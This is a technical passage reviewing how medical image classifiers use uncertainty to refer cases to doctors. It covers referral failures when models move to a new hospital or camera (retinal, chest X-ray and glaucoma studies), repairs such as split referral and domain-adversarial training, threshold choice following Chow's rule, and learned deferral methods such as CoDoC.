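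On American images, referring half the images had raised MC dropout's accuracy from 90.9% to 97.4%. On Indian images, accuracy barely changed and AUC fell sharply. MC dropout misdiagnosed about 387 of the 2,929 Indian images, and the referred half included about 213 of these errors, or 55%. Random referral would have caught 50%, and MC dropout had caught 86% on American images.

For some methods, the most confident diagnoses were wrong more often than the moderately confident ones. When the referral rate rose from 50% to 70%, the ordinary network referred another 586 images, and it was wrong on about 9% of them. It was wrong on 14.6% of the 879 images it retained, which had the lowest uncertainty. The deep ensemble was wrong on about 4% of the newly referred images and about 10% of those it retained.

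MFVI was the least accurate of these four methods on American images, and on Indian images before referral. But referral still worked on the Indian images, where the most uncertain half contained about 75% of MFVI's errors. It would be risky to conclude that hospitals expecting a shift should use MFVI, because a close variant, radial MFVI, which samples the weights slightly differently, failed in much the same way as MC dropout, with an AUC of 0.664 at 70% referral.

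Band and colleagues also repeated the tuning with 733 labelled Indian images added to the validation data. They used these images to choose settings, not to train the networks. Averaged over all referral rates, AUC on the Indian test images rose from 0.80 to 0.86 for MC dropout and from 0.78 to 0.92 for Radial MFVI, but fell from 0.89 to 0.84 for MFVI. MFVI's earlier advantage may therefore have come as much from its settings as from the method.

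Image preparation also affected the results. The researchers used a Gaussian blur to calculate the local average colour, then subtracted it from each image. Widening the blur from a standard deviation of 10 pixels to 15 raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 0.674 to 0.822 on the Indian images. The narrower blur had tended to work better on American images, so tuning on those would have favoured the worse setting for India.

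### What the ordinary AUC missed

Without referral, the networks scored better on Indian images than on American ones. MC dropout, for example, had an AUC of 0.940 in India and 0.914 in the United States. Nearly every method met the NHS minimum for sensitivity and specificity on Indian images, but only the MC dropout networks met it on American images. A hospital that checked only these figures would have concluded that the system transferred well to India.

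If a new camera added 2 to every score f, the eyes would keep the same order and the AUC would not change. But the network classifies an eye as diseased when f is above 0, and its predictive entropy depends on how far f is from 0. A healthy eye that moved from −1 to +1 would become a false alarm, and one that moved from −3 to −1 would still be classified correctly but with more uncertainty. The AUC can therefore be excellent while the uncertainty is high for the wrong images.

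Calibration error was a partial warning sign. For MC dropout, it tripled from 0.03 on the American images to 0.09 on the Indian ones. Researchers call this shift-induced overconfidence, because the network's probabilities are reliable on familiar data but too extreme on new data. Test results from the original site therefore don't guarantee performance elsewhere. When half the images were referred, MC dropout was wrong on 2.6% of the remaining American images and 11.9% of the remaining Indian ones. Calibration error would still have been a poor guide for choosing a method, since MFVI had one of the highest values on Indian images, 0.13, but the best referral curve of the four methods.

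The uncertainty did not rise either. With MC dropout, a randomly chosen Indian image had higher predictive entropy than a randomly chosen American one only 38% of the time. With MFVI, the figure was 51%, about chance. A clinic with a fixed threshold γ might therefore have referred fewer images after the move to India, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

To test whether the much higher rate of disease in the Indian collection was responsible, Band and colleagues resampled the Indian images to match the American mix of grades. The AUC without referral rose further. Referral worked slightly better than before, but at high referral rates it still worked much worse than on American images. This leaves the cameras, the patients and the image quality as likely causes.

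### Confident false alarms

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* and examined which errors remained after referral. They plotted the scores and entropies of a vision transformer with MC dropout, trained on the same American images.

1. Referring the most uncertain images removes those with scores between −L and L, for some limit L. A higher referral rate means a larger L.
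2. On American images, most errors have scores near 0, so referral removes them.
3. On Indian images, the scores of healthy eyes have a long tail on the diseased side. Some healthy eyes are further from 0 than any eye that the network correctly calls healthy.
4. As L grows, referral removes the correctly diagnosed healthy eyes and most of the missed disease, which tends to have low confidence. The false alarms in the tail stay, and they become a growing share of the healthy eyes that remain.

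For example, suppose a new site has 100 images, 56 of healthy eyes and 44 of diseased ones, and the network gives each image one of four scores.

| Score f | Probability of disease | Healthy eyes | Diseased eyes | Network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 24 | 1 | Healthy |
| −1 | 0.27 | 21 | 4 | Healthy |
| +3 | 0.95 | 7 | 18 | Diseased |
| +5 | 0.99 | 4 | 21 | Diseased |

Without referral, accuracy is 84% and the AUC is 0.88, counting ties as half. The 50 images closest to 0 are those in the first two rows, so referring half of the images removes every eye the network classified as healthy. Of the 50 that remain, 39 are diseased and 11 are false alarms, so accuracy falls to 78%. The AUC falls to 0.59.

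This may be less dangerous than the fall in AUC suggests. In the example, referral still protects patients from missed disease, because all five diseased eyes that the network missed go to a doctor. The 11 unchecked errors are healthy people who would see an eye specialist unnecessarily, which would waste the screening programme's time and money. If another camera instead led the network to confidently classify diseased eyes as healthy, the AUC could fall in the same way, but those patients would go home untreated.

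Better training on general images did not solve the problem. Srivastava and colleagues tried REMEDIS, a method meant to help medical networks transfer to new hospitals. It takes a network trained on everyday photographs and trains it further on unlabelled medical images, in this case from both countries. This further training uses contrastive learning, in which the network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. Finally, the network is trained on labelled American images.

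This network had an AUC of 0.95 on Indian images without referral, but its AUC averaged over referral rates was only 0.82 to 0.83. Contrastive learning had made the two collections easier to tell apart. A simple classifier using two summary features correctly identified an image's country 63% of the time before this stage and 74% afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that differences in contrast and resolution caused the separation, since this stage of training does not favour the features that matter for diagnosis.

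### Chest X-rays and possible repairs

The same team then trained models on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on 22,325 from ChestX-ray14, both public collections, for five findings such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Referral failed clearly for three of the five. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, AUC and accuracy fell with every method except the two successful repairs after about a quarter of the images had been referred.

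The first of these, split referral, leaves the network unchanged. It separately ranks the images the network classifies as healthy and those it classifies as diseased, then refers the same share of each group. In the example above, it would refer the 25 images with a score of −1 and the 25 with a score of +3. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise to 90% and the AUC to 0.91. Five errors would remain instead of 11, but one would be a missed disease, whereas ordinary referral left no missed disease. A clinic that fears missed disease more than false alarms might reasonably prefer ordinary referral here.

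Three of the researchers had presented referral repairs in an earlier workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*. The later paper includes a proof that split referral raises accuracy under one condition. If the network calls a share w of all images diseased, accuracy at coverage c is

accuracy(c) = (1 − w) × P₀(c) + w × P₁(c)

where P₀ is the share of retained "healthy" diagnoses that are correct and P₁ is the share of retained "diseased" diagnoses that are correct. Since split referral takes equally from both groups, w never changes. If the true frequency of disease rises steadily with the predicted probability, removing the least certain images raises both P₀ and P₁, and accuracy has to rise. The probabilities need not be well calibrated, only in the right order. A severe shift could break even that condition.

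The second repair, domain-adversarial training, adds a second output to the network that predicts which collection each image came from. Training adjusts the shared layers to make that prediction fail while keeping the diagnosis accurate. This discourages the network from using features that differ between the sites.

The table compares these repairs with other approaches on images from the new sites. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and is averaged here over referral rates from 0% to 95%. Higher values are better, unlike with the AURC used earlier.

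| Method | Retina, AUC without referral | Retina, average AUC | Chest, balanced accuracy without referral | Chest, average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 0.951 | 0.868 | 0.730 | 0.754 |
| MC dropout | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.947 | 0.827 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Importance weighting | 0.946 | 0.851 | 0.730 | 0.761 |
| Split referral | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.730 | 0.844 |
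| Domain-adversarial training | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.750 | 0.846 |

The methods perform nearly equally without referral, so almost all of the difference comes from how well their uncertainty estimates rank their errors. MC dropout was hardly better than the ordinary network on retinal images and slightly worse on chest X-rays. Srivastava and colleagues chose the settings using data from the original sites, which makes the success of the two repairs more convincing.

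The chest X-ray results, however, reflect several changes at once. Between 46% and 59% of the training images were positive, depending on the finding, compared with 2% to 12% of the test images. That difference alone can cause confident false alarms. If an X-ray's appearance is equally common in healthy and diseased people, the right probability of disease is 0.5 when half of patients are diseased and 0.05 when one in 20 is. A network trained on the first population will overestimate that probability in the second, even with the same scanner. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports using different methods for the two collections, so some apparent errors may be disagreements over labelling.

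Split referral needs no labels or retraining, but it does need a batch of images from the new site, because each image's rank depends on the others. Syrykh's lymphoma study had found a similar benefit from using a separate uncertainty threshold for each diagnosis.

Domain-adversarial training needs unlabelled images from the new site before the system goes into use. Srivastava and colleagues used 733 retinal images and 89,795 chest X-rays. The method also performed worse on retinal images from the original source, with an average AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.930 for the ordinary network. A hospital that keeps its old cameras alongside new ones would have to decide whether worse performance on images from the old ones is acceptable.

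Importance weighting also needs unlabelled images from the new site, and gives more weight to training images that resemble them. A classifier estimates the probability g that a training image came from the new site, and the image's weight is g / (1 − g). When the sites are easy to tell apart, a few unusual training images get very large weights. A lower learning rate made the method work on the Indian images, but referral on American images then became much worse.

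### Why sampled networks agree far from the data

MC dropout might seem well suited to unfamiliar images, because networks that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. But they do not have to disagree. Suppose that training images vary along two features, x₁ and x₂, and lie within about 3 units of the origin. Three sampled networks separate healthy from diseased images with slightly different lines:

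f = 0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂

f = 1.0x₁

f = 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂

For an unfamiliar image at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 10, the three networks give scores of −3, 0 and 3, or probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.45, so the image would go to a doctor. An image at x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0 is just as far from the training data, but its scores are 8, 10 and 12. These all correspond to probabilities of almost exactly 1, so the standard deviation and predictive entropy are close to zero. The sampled networks disagree only in regions where a plausible boundary passes.

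Leibig and colleagues gave their retinal networks 49,101 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and scenes in 1,000 categories. None of these photographs showed a retina, so ideally σ would have been high for all of them. On average it was higher than for retinal images, especially when the task was to detect moderate disease. But the distributions overlapped because many retinal images from Kaggle were difficult to diagnose and also had high σ, so a threshold on σ could not reliably separate difficult retinal images from photographs of other things.

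They then measured familiarity directly. Using the Kaggle training images, they trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 512 features from the first network's last hidden layer into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar feature patterns well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. The errors were clearly higher for ImageNet photographs than for retinal ones.

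This would be a sensible extra check, but everyday photographs are an easy test, and a clinic is more likely to receive retinal photographs from a new camera. Reconstruction errors for Messidor, the French collection, were only slightly higher than for the Kaggle test images. That is reassuring because the networks did well on Messidor, but it doesn't show whether the check would have flagged the Indian images.

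### Other hospitals, later patients and added noise

Even when uncertainty rises at a new hospital, it may not identify the errors there. Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, trained networks to predict the risk of cardiovascular disease from ultrasound images of the carotid arteries in the neck. They tested them on 87 images from Attikon University Hospital in Greece and on 780 breast ultrasounds. The table gives the chance that the uncertainty ranks a pair of images correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

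| What the uncertainty should pick out | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the original test data | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Errors at the Greek hospital | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Greek hospital images among the original ones | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Breast images among the original ones | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Of the two methods, the deep ensemble ranked errors better on the original data, but it did worse than chance on the Greek images. Both methods still distinguished the Greek images from the original data fairly well. With only 87 images, the estimates are rough, and the classifiers were already weak on the original test set, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.65. The definition of high risk also changed. In the training data it depended on cardiovascular events at the start of the study or within three years, while at the Greek hospital it meant having symptoms or an artery more than 70% narrowed.

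The lymphoma slides from Dijon also raised the uncertainty without making referral useful, but Dolezal and colleagues' lung cancer thresholds worked well on two outside collections.

A shift can also happen at one site over time, as patients, treatments or the disease change. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a test on a Mexican COVID-19 dataset, in which the researchers updated a classifier with new data each quarter. They measured epistemic uncertainty with MC dropout and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the values in each training period. As the gap between training and testing grew, predictions below the threshold stayed about equally good, and most errors had uncertainty above it. However, a fixed threshold can flag far more than 5% of cases when the data change, and staff would have to review them all.

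Adding noise or blur to test images is an easier way to imitate a shift, and the labels stay correct because the patients are the same. But noise mostly removes information, whereas a new camera can also add patterns that resemble disease, and a new hospital may have different patients and labelling rules. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results. In Maganti's study, mild noise and blur harmed the uncertainty ranking far more than a move to two other real collections did. On the evidence so far, a test with artificial noise cannot replace one on images from the hospital that will use the system.

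### When referral survives a shift

Leibig and colleagues trained on the same American collection as Band and colleagues, and their referrals still worked on the French images of Messidor. But Srivastava and colleagues found that the AUC of an MC dropout network on Indian images fell steeply once the referral rate passed 10%.

The AUC without referral does not explain the difference, because in both cases it was higher on the new images than on those from the original dataset. A rise in uncertainty does not explain it either.

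| New images | Did uncertainty rise? | Did referral still help? |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas, United States to France | No, the average σ was lower | Yes |
| Retinas, United States to India | No | Barely, with MC dropout |
| Lymph nodes, Toulouse to Dijon | Yes | No |
| Carotid arteries, original data to the Greek hospital | Yes | Little or not at all |

A network can detect unfamiliar images without being able to rank them by how likely it is to misclassify them, and the reverse is also possible. Referral depends on the ranking, which still works if the errors at the new site lie close to the decision boundary. That is plausible for the French images, because their features resembled the training data and most were easy to diagnose, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

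The most useful check for a clinic is to have experts label a random sample of the images that the system would not refer. For example, a clinic might expect the 2.6% error rate that MC dropout had on retained American images and want to know whether the real rate is closer to the 11.9% on Indian images. In a sample of 100, six or more errors would occur about 98% of the time at the Indian rate and about 5% of the time at the American rate. A sample of this size would detect a failure as large as the Indian one, but would be too small to measure the rate of missed disease if only a few of the 100 patients have the disease.

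A clinic can run some checks without labels. Most eyes in a screening population are healthy, so most confident diagnoses should be "healthy". If the share of "diseased" diagnoses among the remaining images climbs steeply as more images are referred, confident false alarms are a likely cause. In the four-score example, the network calls 50% of all images diseased, but 100% of those that remain after half are referred. A clinic can also monitor how many images exceed a fixed referral threshold. A sudden increase is a reason to investigate, but a steady rate does not prove that the network is safe, as the Indian images showed.

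Srivastava and colleagues recommend testing a system on data from the population it will serve before putting it into use. A clinic should repeat that test when it changes its cameras or image-processing software, because widening one blur by five pixels changed the deep ensemble's AUC by 0.15.

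## Uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral compared

A network that ranks a hospital's images well still needs a rule for when to refer them. Most of the systems described so far compare an uncertainty estimate with a threshold. Learned deferral instead trains a model to choose between answering and handing the case to a doctor, ideally using information about which cases doctors get wrong.

### Choosing a threshold

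A clinic can derive its threshold from a target accuracy, from the number of images its experts have time to read, or from the penalties it assigns to errors and referrals. Chow showed in 1970 how to use the penalties. If a wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1 and a referral has a penalty of c, the clinic minimizes its expected penalty by referring an image when the probability that its diagnosis is wrong exceeds c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) expresses the equivalent rule as referring an image when its most likely class has a probability of 1 − c or less.

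Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a screening clinic £1,000 on average and an expert's reading costs £50. Then c is 0.05, and the clinic should refer any image whose top probability is below 0.95. At 0.97, the expected cost of an error is £30, which is less than the cost of a reading. At 0.90, it is £100, so referring the image saves money.

Missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm, so the range of probabilities that justify referral is not centred on 0.5. Suppose a missed case costs £10,000, a false alarm £500 and an expert reading £50. An eye with disease probability p then costs an average of £10,000p if the network classifies it as healthy and £500(1 − p) if the network classifies it as diseased. Referral is cheapest when both amounts exceed £50, which happens for p between 0.005 and 0.9. An eye with p = 0.02 should therefore go to an expert, while one with p = 0.92 should not.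 Ranking by predictive entropy would refer the second eye first, because 0.92 is closer to 0.5.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that an accuracy target and a limit on referrals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. Each depends on the conditional risk, the average cost of the best available diagnosis d for image x:

r(x) = min over d of Σ_y p(y | x) × cost(d, y)

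The best policy is always to refer the images with the highest r(x), and only the threshold differs. To meet a budget or an accuracy target, an uncertainty score only has to rank images in the same order as r(x). Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, so it depends more on calibration. The standard deviation across MC dropout passes does not guarantee even the correct order, since it is zero when every pass returns 0.5.

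*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a network's always do. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, an idea later used in split referral and in the lymphoma study.

### Fixing the threshold before the patients arrive

Published referral curves come from ranking a complete test set by uncertainty and referring a fixed share of it, such as 20% or 50%. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it cannot know whether an image will be among the most uncertain fifth of that year's images. It could rank each day's images together, but if patients are waiting for an answer, it has to set the threshold in advance from earlier images.

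Chance alone makes such a threshold inexact. If a clinic sets it to refer 20 of 100 validation images, the long-run referral rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points if it refers 200 of 1,000. Setting a threshold to meet an accuracy target also requires labelled images. If 40 of 1,000 retained validation images have a wrong diagnosis, the observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be 5.2%, so a clinic that promises at most 5% needs a stricter threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends using conservative bounds of this kind, collecting large validation sets, and averaging the threshold over several splits of the data.

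In their thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues set a mutual information threshold separately in each of five splits, aiming to let 80% of images through, and the thresholds were fairly consistent. The system then also referred images with an intermediate probability of cancer, which reduced coverage further. A clinic planning its radiologists' time would need to count both groups of referred images.

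A new site can change the referral rate far more than chance does. With the Toulouse lymphoma threshold, a laboratory that had planned for 10 referrals per 100 slides would have received over 50 per 100 external slides. Moving from American to Indian retinal photographs might instead have reduced referrals.

Research from 2026 on other tasks shows that a transferred threshold can preserve accuracy, coverage or neither. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) applied the same confidence threshold to a model that saw either 18 frames of a video or 6. The error rate on answered questions barely changed (9.4% and 9.3%), but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. *CARE* (2026), which presents a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, transferred thresholds between datasets, and 19 of 20 stayed within the 15% risk limit. The thresholds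 had been strict enough on their original datasets to leave a margin below the limit, but they were inefficient on the new ones, and the paper recommends recalibrating.

*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) set thresholds so that a network would miss no more than 10% of each organ. The thresholds worked on held-out scans from the same collection, but on a second collection the network exceeded the limit for seven of the 12 organs. For the two adrenal glands, the limit held only because the threshold was zero, which marks everything as part of the organ.

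Resetting the threshold can restore accuracy, but it usually increases referrals. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the old threshold's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

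A change in the correct answers was harder to handle because unlabelled requests looked the same as before. After a 5% change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A hospital faces the same difficulty if its definition of disease changes but its images do not.

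### Training a model to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, but doctors are better at some cases than others. Suppose a network has a 70% chance of being right about one image and a 90% chance for another, while the doctor's chances are 60% and 98%. A threshold on the network's uncertainty would refer the first image before the second. To get the most correct diagnoses, the clinic should leave the first image to the network and refer the second to the doctor.

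Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a network towards this rule. They give it one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary classes, and apply the softmax to all of them. Each training example needs the image, the true label y and an expert's answer m. The loss is

loss = −log p_y − 1(m = y) × log p_defer

where 1(m = y) is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for healthy, 0.2 for diseased and 0.3 for "defer", and the eye is healthy. If the expert was wrong, the loss is 0.69 and training raises only the output for "healthy". If the expert was right, the loss is 1.90, and raising "defer" also reduces it.

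Now let h be the expert's chance of being right about images like this one, and let η_k be the probability of class k. The loss is lowest when

p_k = η_k / (1 + h) and p_defer = h / (1 + h)

so "defer" is the largest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best answer. With η = 0.8 for diseased, 0.2 for healthy and h = 0.9, the outputs are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, and the image goes to the expert.

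The formula is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of errors the team makes, which changes in jumps and so cannot be used directly for training. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule. This result applies less directly to a network of limited size. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a loss that is guaranteed to find an error-free team if the available models can form one. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss lacks this guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) developed losses that have both this guarantee and consistency.

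*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train a learned deferral system. One-stage training learns diagnosis and deferral together. Two-stage training learns diagnosis first and then adds a deferral model, so it also works with an existing network that can't be changed.

One-stage training can help when a model is too simple to handle every case. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the classifier can separate classes only with a straight line. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one trained with the expert's answers can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. In 200 simulations of a similar problem, one-stage training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the classifier and the expert model separately, but only with a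 setting that made the classifier ignore examples the expert got right.

### Predicting where doctors disagree

To model the human side, a developer needs to know which images doctors find hard. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained networks to predict this from retinal photographs that several doctors had graded. They measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random (with replacement) differ:

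U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of doctors who chose grade k. If three doctors say grade 1 and two say grade 2, U is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.48.

Raghu and colleagues argue for training a network to predict U directly, rather than calculating it from the output probabilities of a classifier trained on the doctors' grades, because doctors often know more than the photograph shows. Suppose a photograph fits two equally common kinds of patient, and the medical history leads every doctor to give grade 1 to one kind and grade 3 to the other. A classifier that sees only the photograph gives each grade a probability of 0.5, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. But the doctors never disagree about the same patient, so a network trained on their actual disagreement would learn to predict 0.

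The direct method was slightly better in every comparison. Its AUC for identifying high disagreement was 0.781, against 0.766 for the best classifier. On a smaller set of images that specialists had discussed until they agreed on a grade, its AUC for predicting when the majority grade would differ from the agreed one was 0.810, against 0.790. The direct method ranked these images about as well as five doctors' grades would, and the classifiers about as well as four.

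High disagreement is a good reason to ask for a second opinion, but it does little to justify replacing a network's diagnosis with one doctor's. In a companion paper, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), the same team addressed that choice by predicting both the doctors' error and the network's error for each image and giving the network the images where it had the largest advantage. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the network alone, and about 3.5% when the images were divided between them.

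Some of this gain came from extra human readings. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings and the network takes 400 of 1,000 images, the other 600 can get an average of 1.67 readings each. The network made no errors on about 40% of the images, so a clinic could automate many cases even if it considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's.

### CoDoC and locked diagnostic products

A hospital that buys a diagnostic product usually cannot retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) presents CoDoC, a two-stage system designed for this situation. CoDoC needs only the product's confidence score for each image.

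1. Collect tuning cases with the product's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate how often the clinicians and the product are right at each score, smoothing across nearby scores.
3. Choose how much weight to give to missed disease and to false alarms.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinicians come out ahead.

The German breast-screening study had instead searched for the pair of thresholds that worked best on its tuning data. When those data contain few cancers, many pairs can do equally well, so the search can't identify which will work best on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that both methods gave nearly the same results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

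The table gives sensitivity and then specificity. In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Product alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, Britain | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| Breast cancer, United States | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
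| Tuberculosis, fifth product | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In Britain, CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The American sensitivity estimates are based on only about 30 cancers. For tuberculosis, CoDoC significantly improved three of five commercial products. To see whether a better rule could have helped the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule defer scores in up to ten separate ranges, which they fitted to the test data. This barely improved the results, so no rule based on those scores alone could have added much. A clinic could run the same check before building a referral system.

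CoDoC also helped when the researchers tested a breast-cancer model at an American screening centre it had not been trained on, where the model's accuracy fell. They left the model unchanged and refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. Specificity was then 3.2 points higher than the local readers', with no significant loss of sensitivity and 55% fewer readings. They report gains with as few as 40 local cases. These results support refitting the rule at each site, but do not show that a rule fitted at one hospital would work at another without refitting.

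Real clinicians made the decisions, but all the referrals were simulated on stored cases. The simulations assume that clinicians read deferred images without seeing the product's output. Google funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

### Seven methods on 101,442 glaucoma images

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches directly. They expected uncertainty estimates to work better on unfamiliar images, because a learned deferral rule may depend on details of its training data. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye, in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed the disease. A tenth of the images formed the test set, so it contained roughly 300 glaucoma cases.

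All seven methods used a ResNet-50. The one-stage method used the 2024 loss described above. The two-stage method trained an ensemble and then a small network that received the ensemble's outputs and uncertainties. The five uncertainty methods were plain softmax, a deep ensemble, MC dropout, a Bayesian network trained with a refinement of Bayes by Backprop, and SWAG. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights recorded during ordinary training and samples networks from it. Unlike MFVI, it captures some correlations between weights.

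The table shows results without deferral. The last two columns are for Chákṣu, a collection that includes photographs from a camera absent from the training data.

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Glaucoma detected | AUC, new camera | Glaucoma detected, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.810 | 0.735 | 53% | 0.411 | 4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 0.735 | 49% | 0.532 | 4% |
| MC dropout | 0.827 | 0.766 | 65% | 0.575 | 29% |
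| Bayes by Backprop variant | 0.799 | 0.674 | 39% | 0.606 | 17% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.766 | 71% | 0.583 | 71% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.836 | 0.746 | 64% | 0.567 | 58% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.818 | 0.711 | 44% | 0.569 | 0% |

Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy on the retained images at different deferral rates. They varied the rate by moving a threshold in 200 steps for the uncertainty methods and by training ten models with different deferral costs for each learned method. Both learned methods improved at first as the deferral rate rose, but one got worse beyond about 15% and the other beyond about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate, and settings that gave high rates were hard to find. The two-stage model mostly deferred glaucoma images, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly.

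Balanced accuracy rose as more images were deferred with SWAG, the Bayes by Backprop variant and plain softmax, but fell steadily with MC dropout. Thresholds for the uncertainty methods were also hard to set. Most deferral rates were close to zero because the networks were overconfident, yet a slightly lower threshold could defer every image. For the Bayes by Backprop variant, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

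Five levels of noise or blur were added to the test set to imitate unfamiliar images. Blur had little effect on most methods. Under moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayes by Backprop variant still improved with deferral, while the two-stage model got worse at every deferral rate. With the one-stage model, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led to fewer deferrals. SWAG had the best results overall.

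No method was accurate enough on the new camera's images for deferral to be worth testing. SWAG detected 71% of the glaucoma cases but gave false alarms for 79% of the healthy eyes. The published percentages fit a test set of only 24 glaucoma cases and 117 healthy ones, so the differences between methods mean little. The claim that uncertainty estimates are more robust therefore rests on tests with artificial noise and blur, not on a real change of hospital.

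### How much the glaucoma result settles

The study had no data on doctors' decisions, so it could not test the main theoretical advantage of learned deferral. Its two-stage loss replaces the expert's answer with a constant β:

loss = −log p_y − β × log p_defer

By the same calculation as before, this is lowest when the model defers every image whose top class probability is below β, which is Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 1 − β. The one-stage loss also has a fixed penalty and does not include an expert. In theory, these models were therefore learning the same rule a clinic gets by thresholding well-calibrated softmax probabilities. Their poor results show how badly the training worked, not how useful it is to know where doctors err.

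Overconfidence would also explain the sensitivity to cost. If most images have a top probability above 0.99, moving β from 0.98 to 0.995 can change the deferral rate a lot. Retraining for every cost may have made this worse. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained a model once for a given expert, ranked images by how far the "defer" output exceeded the best class output, and varied the threshold for deferral along that ranking.

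Balanced accuracy on the retained images may also make the two-stage model look worse than it is. Suppose a network detects 200 of 300 glaucoma cases, then defers 150 of the detected cases and 50 of the missed ones. It detects only half of the 100 retained cases, compared with two-thirds of all cases, so balanced accuracy can fall even though the number of missed cases that no doctor sees has dropped from 100 to 50. Wundram and Baumgartner plot the share of glaucoma cases deferred but do not report how many missed cases were retained.

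The glaucoma study tested a minimal version of MC dropout, with dropout in only one layer, just before the output, a rate of 0.2 and ten passes. All ten passes therefore used the same image features and differed only in how they combined them. Leibig and colleagues, whose referrals did help, used dropout throughout the network and ten times as many passes. The glaucoma study is a reason not to assume that any use of dropout gives a useful ranking, but it does not overturn the better results on diabetic retinopathy.

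The evidence for learned deferral also has gaps. Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who was always right when the patient had a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Across five findings, the best AUC with their loss was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than with Raghu and colleagues' approach, which estimates confidence separately for the network and the expert. Thresholding the network's confidence alone did worse still. When the simulated radiologist was right 70% of the time on all images, the advantage over Raghu and colleagues' approach shrank to between 0.003 and 0.010. This fits the theory, but real radiologists' errors are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern, and the comparison did not include MC dropout.

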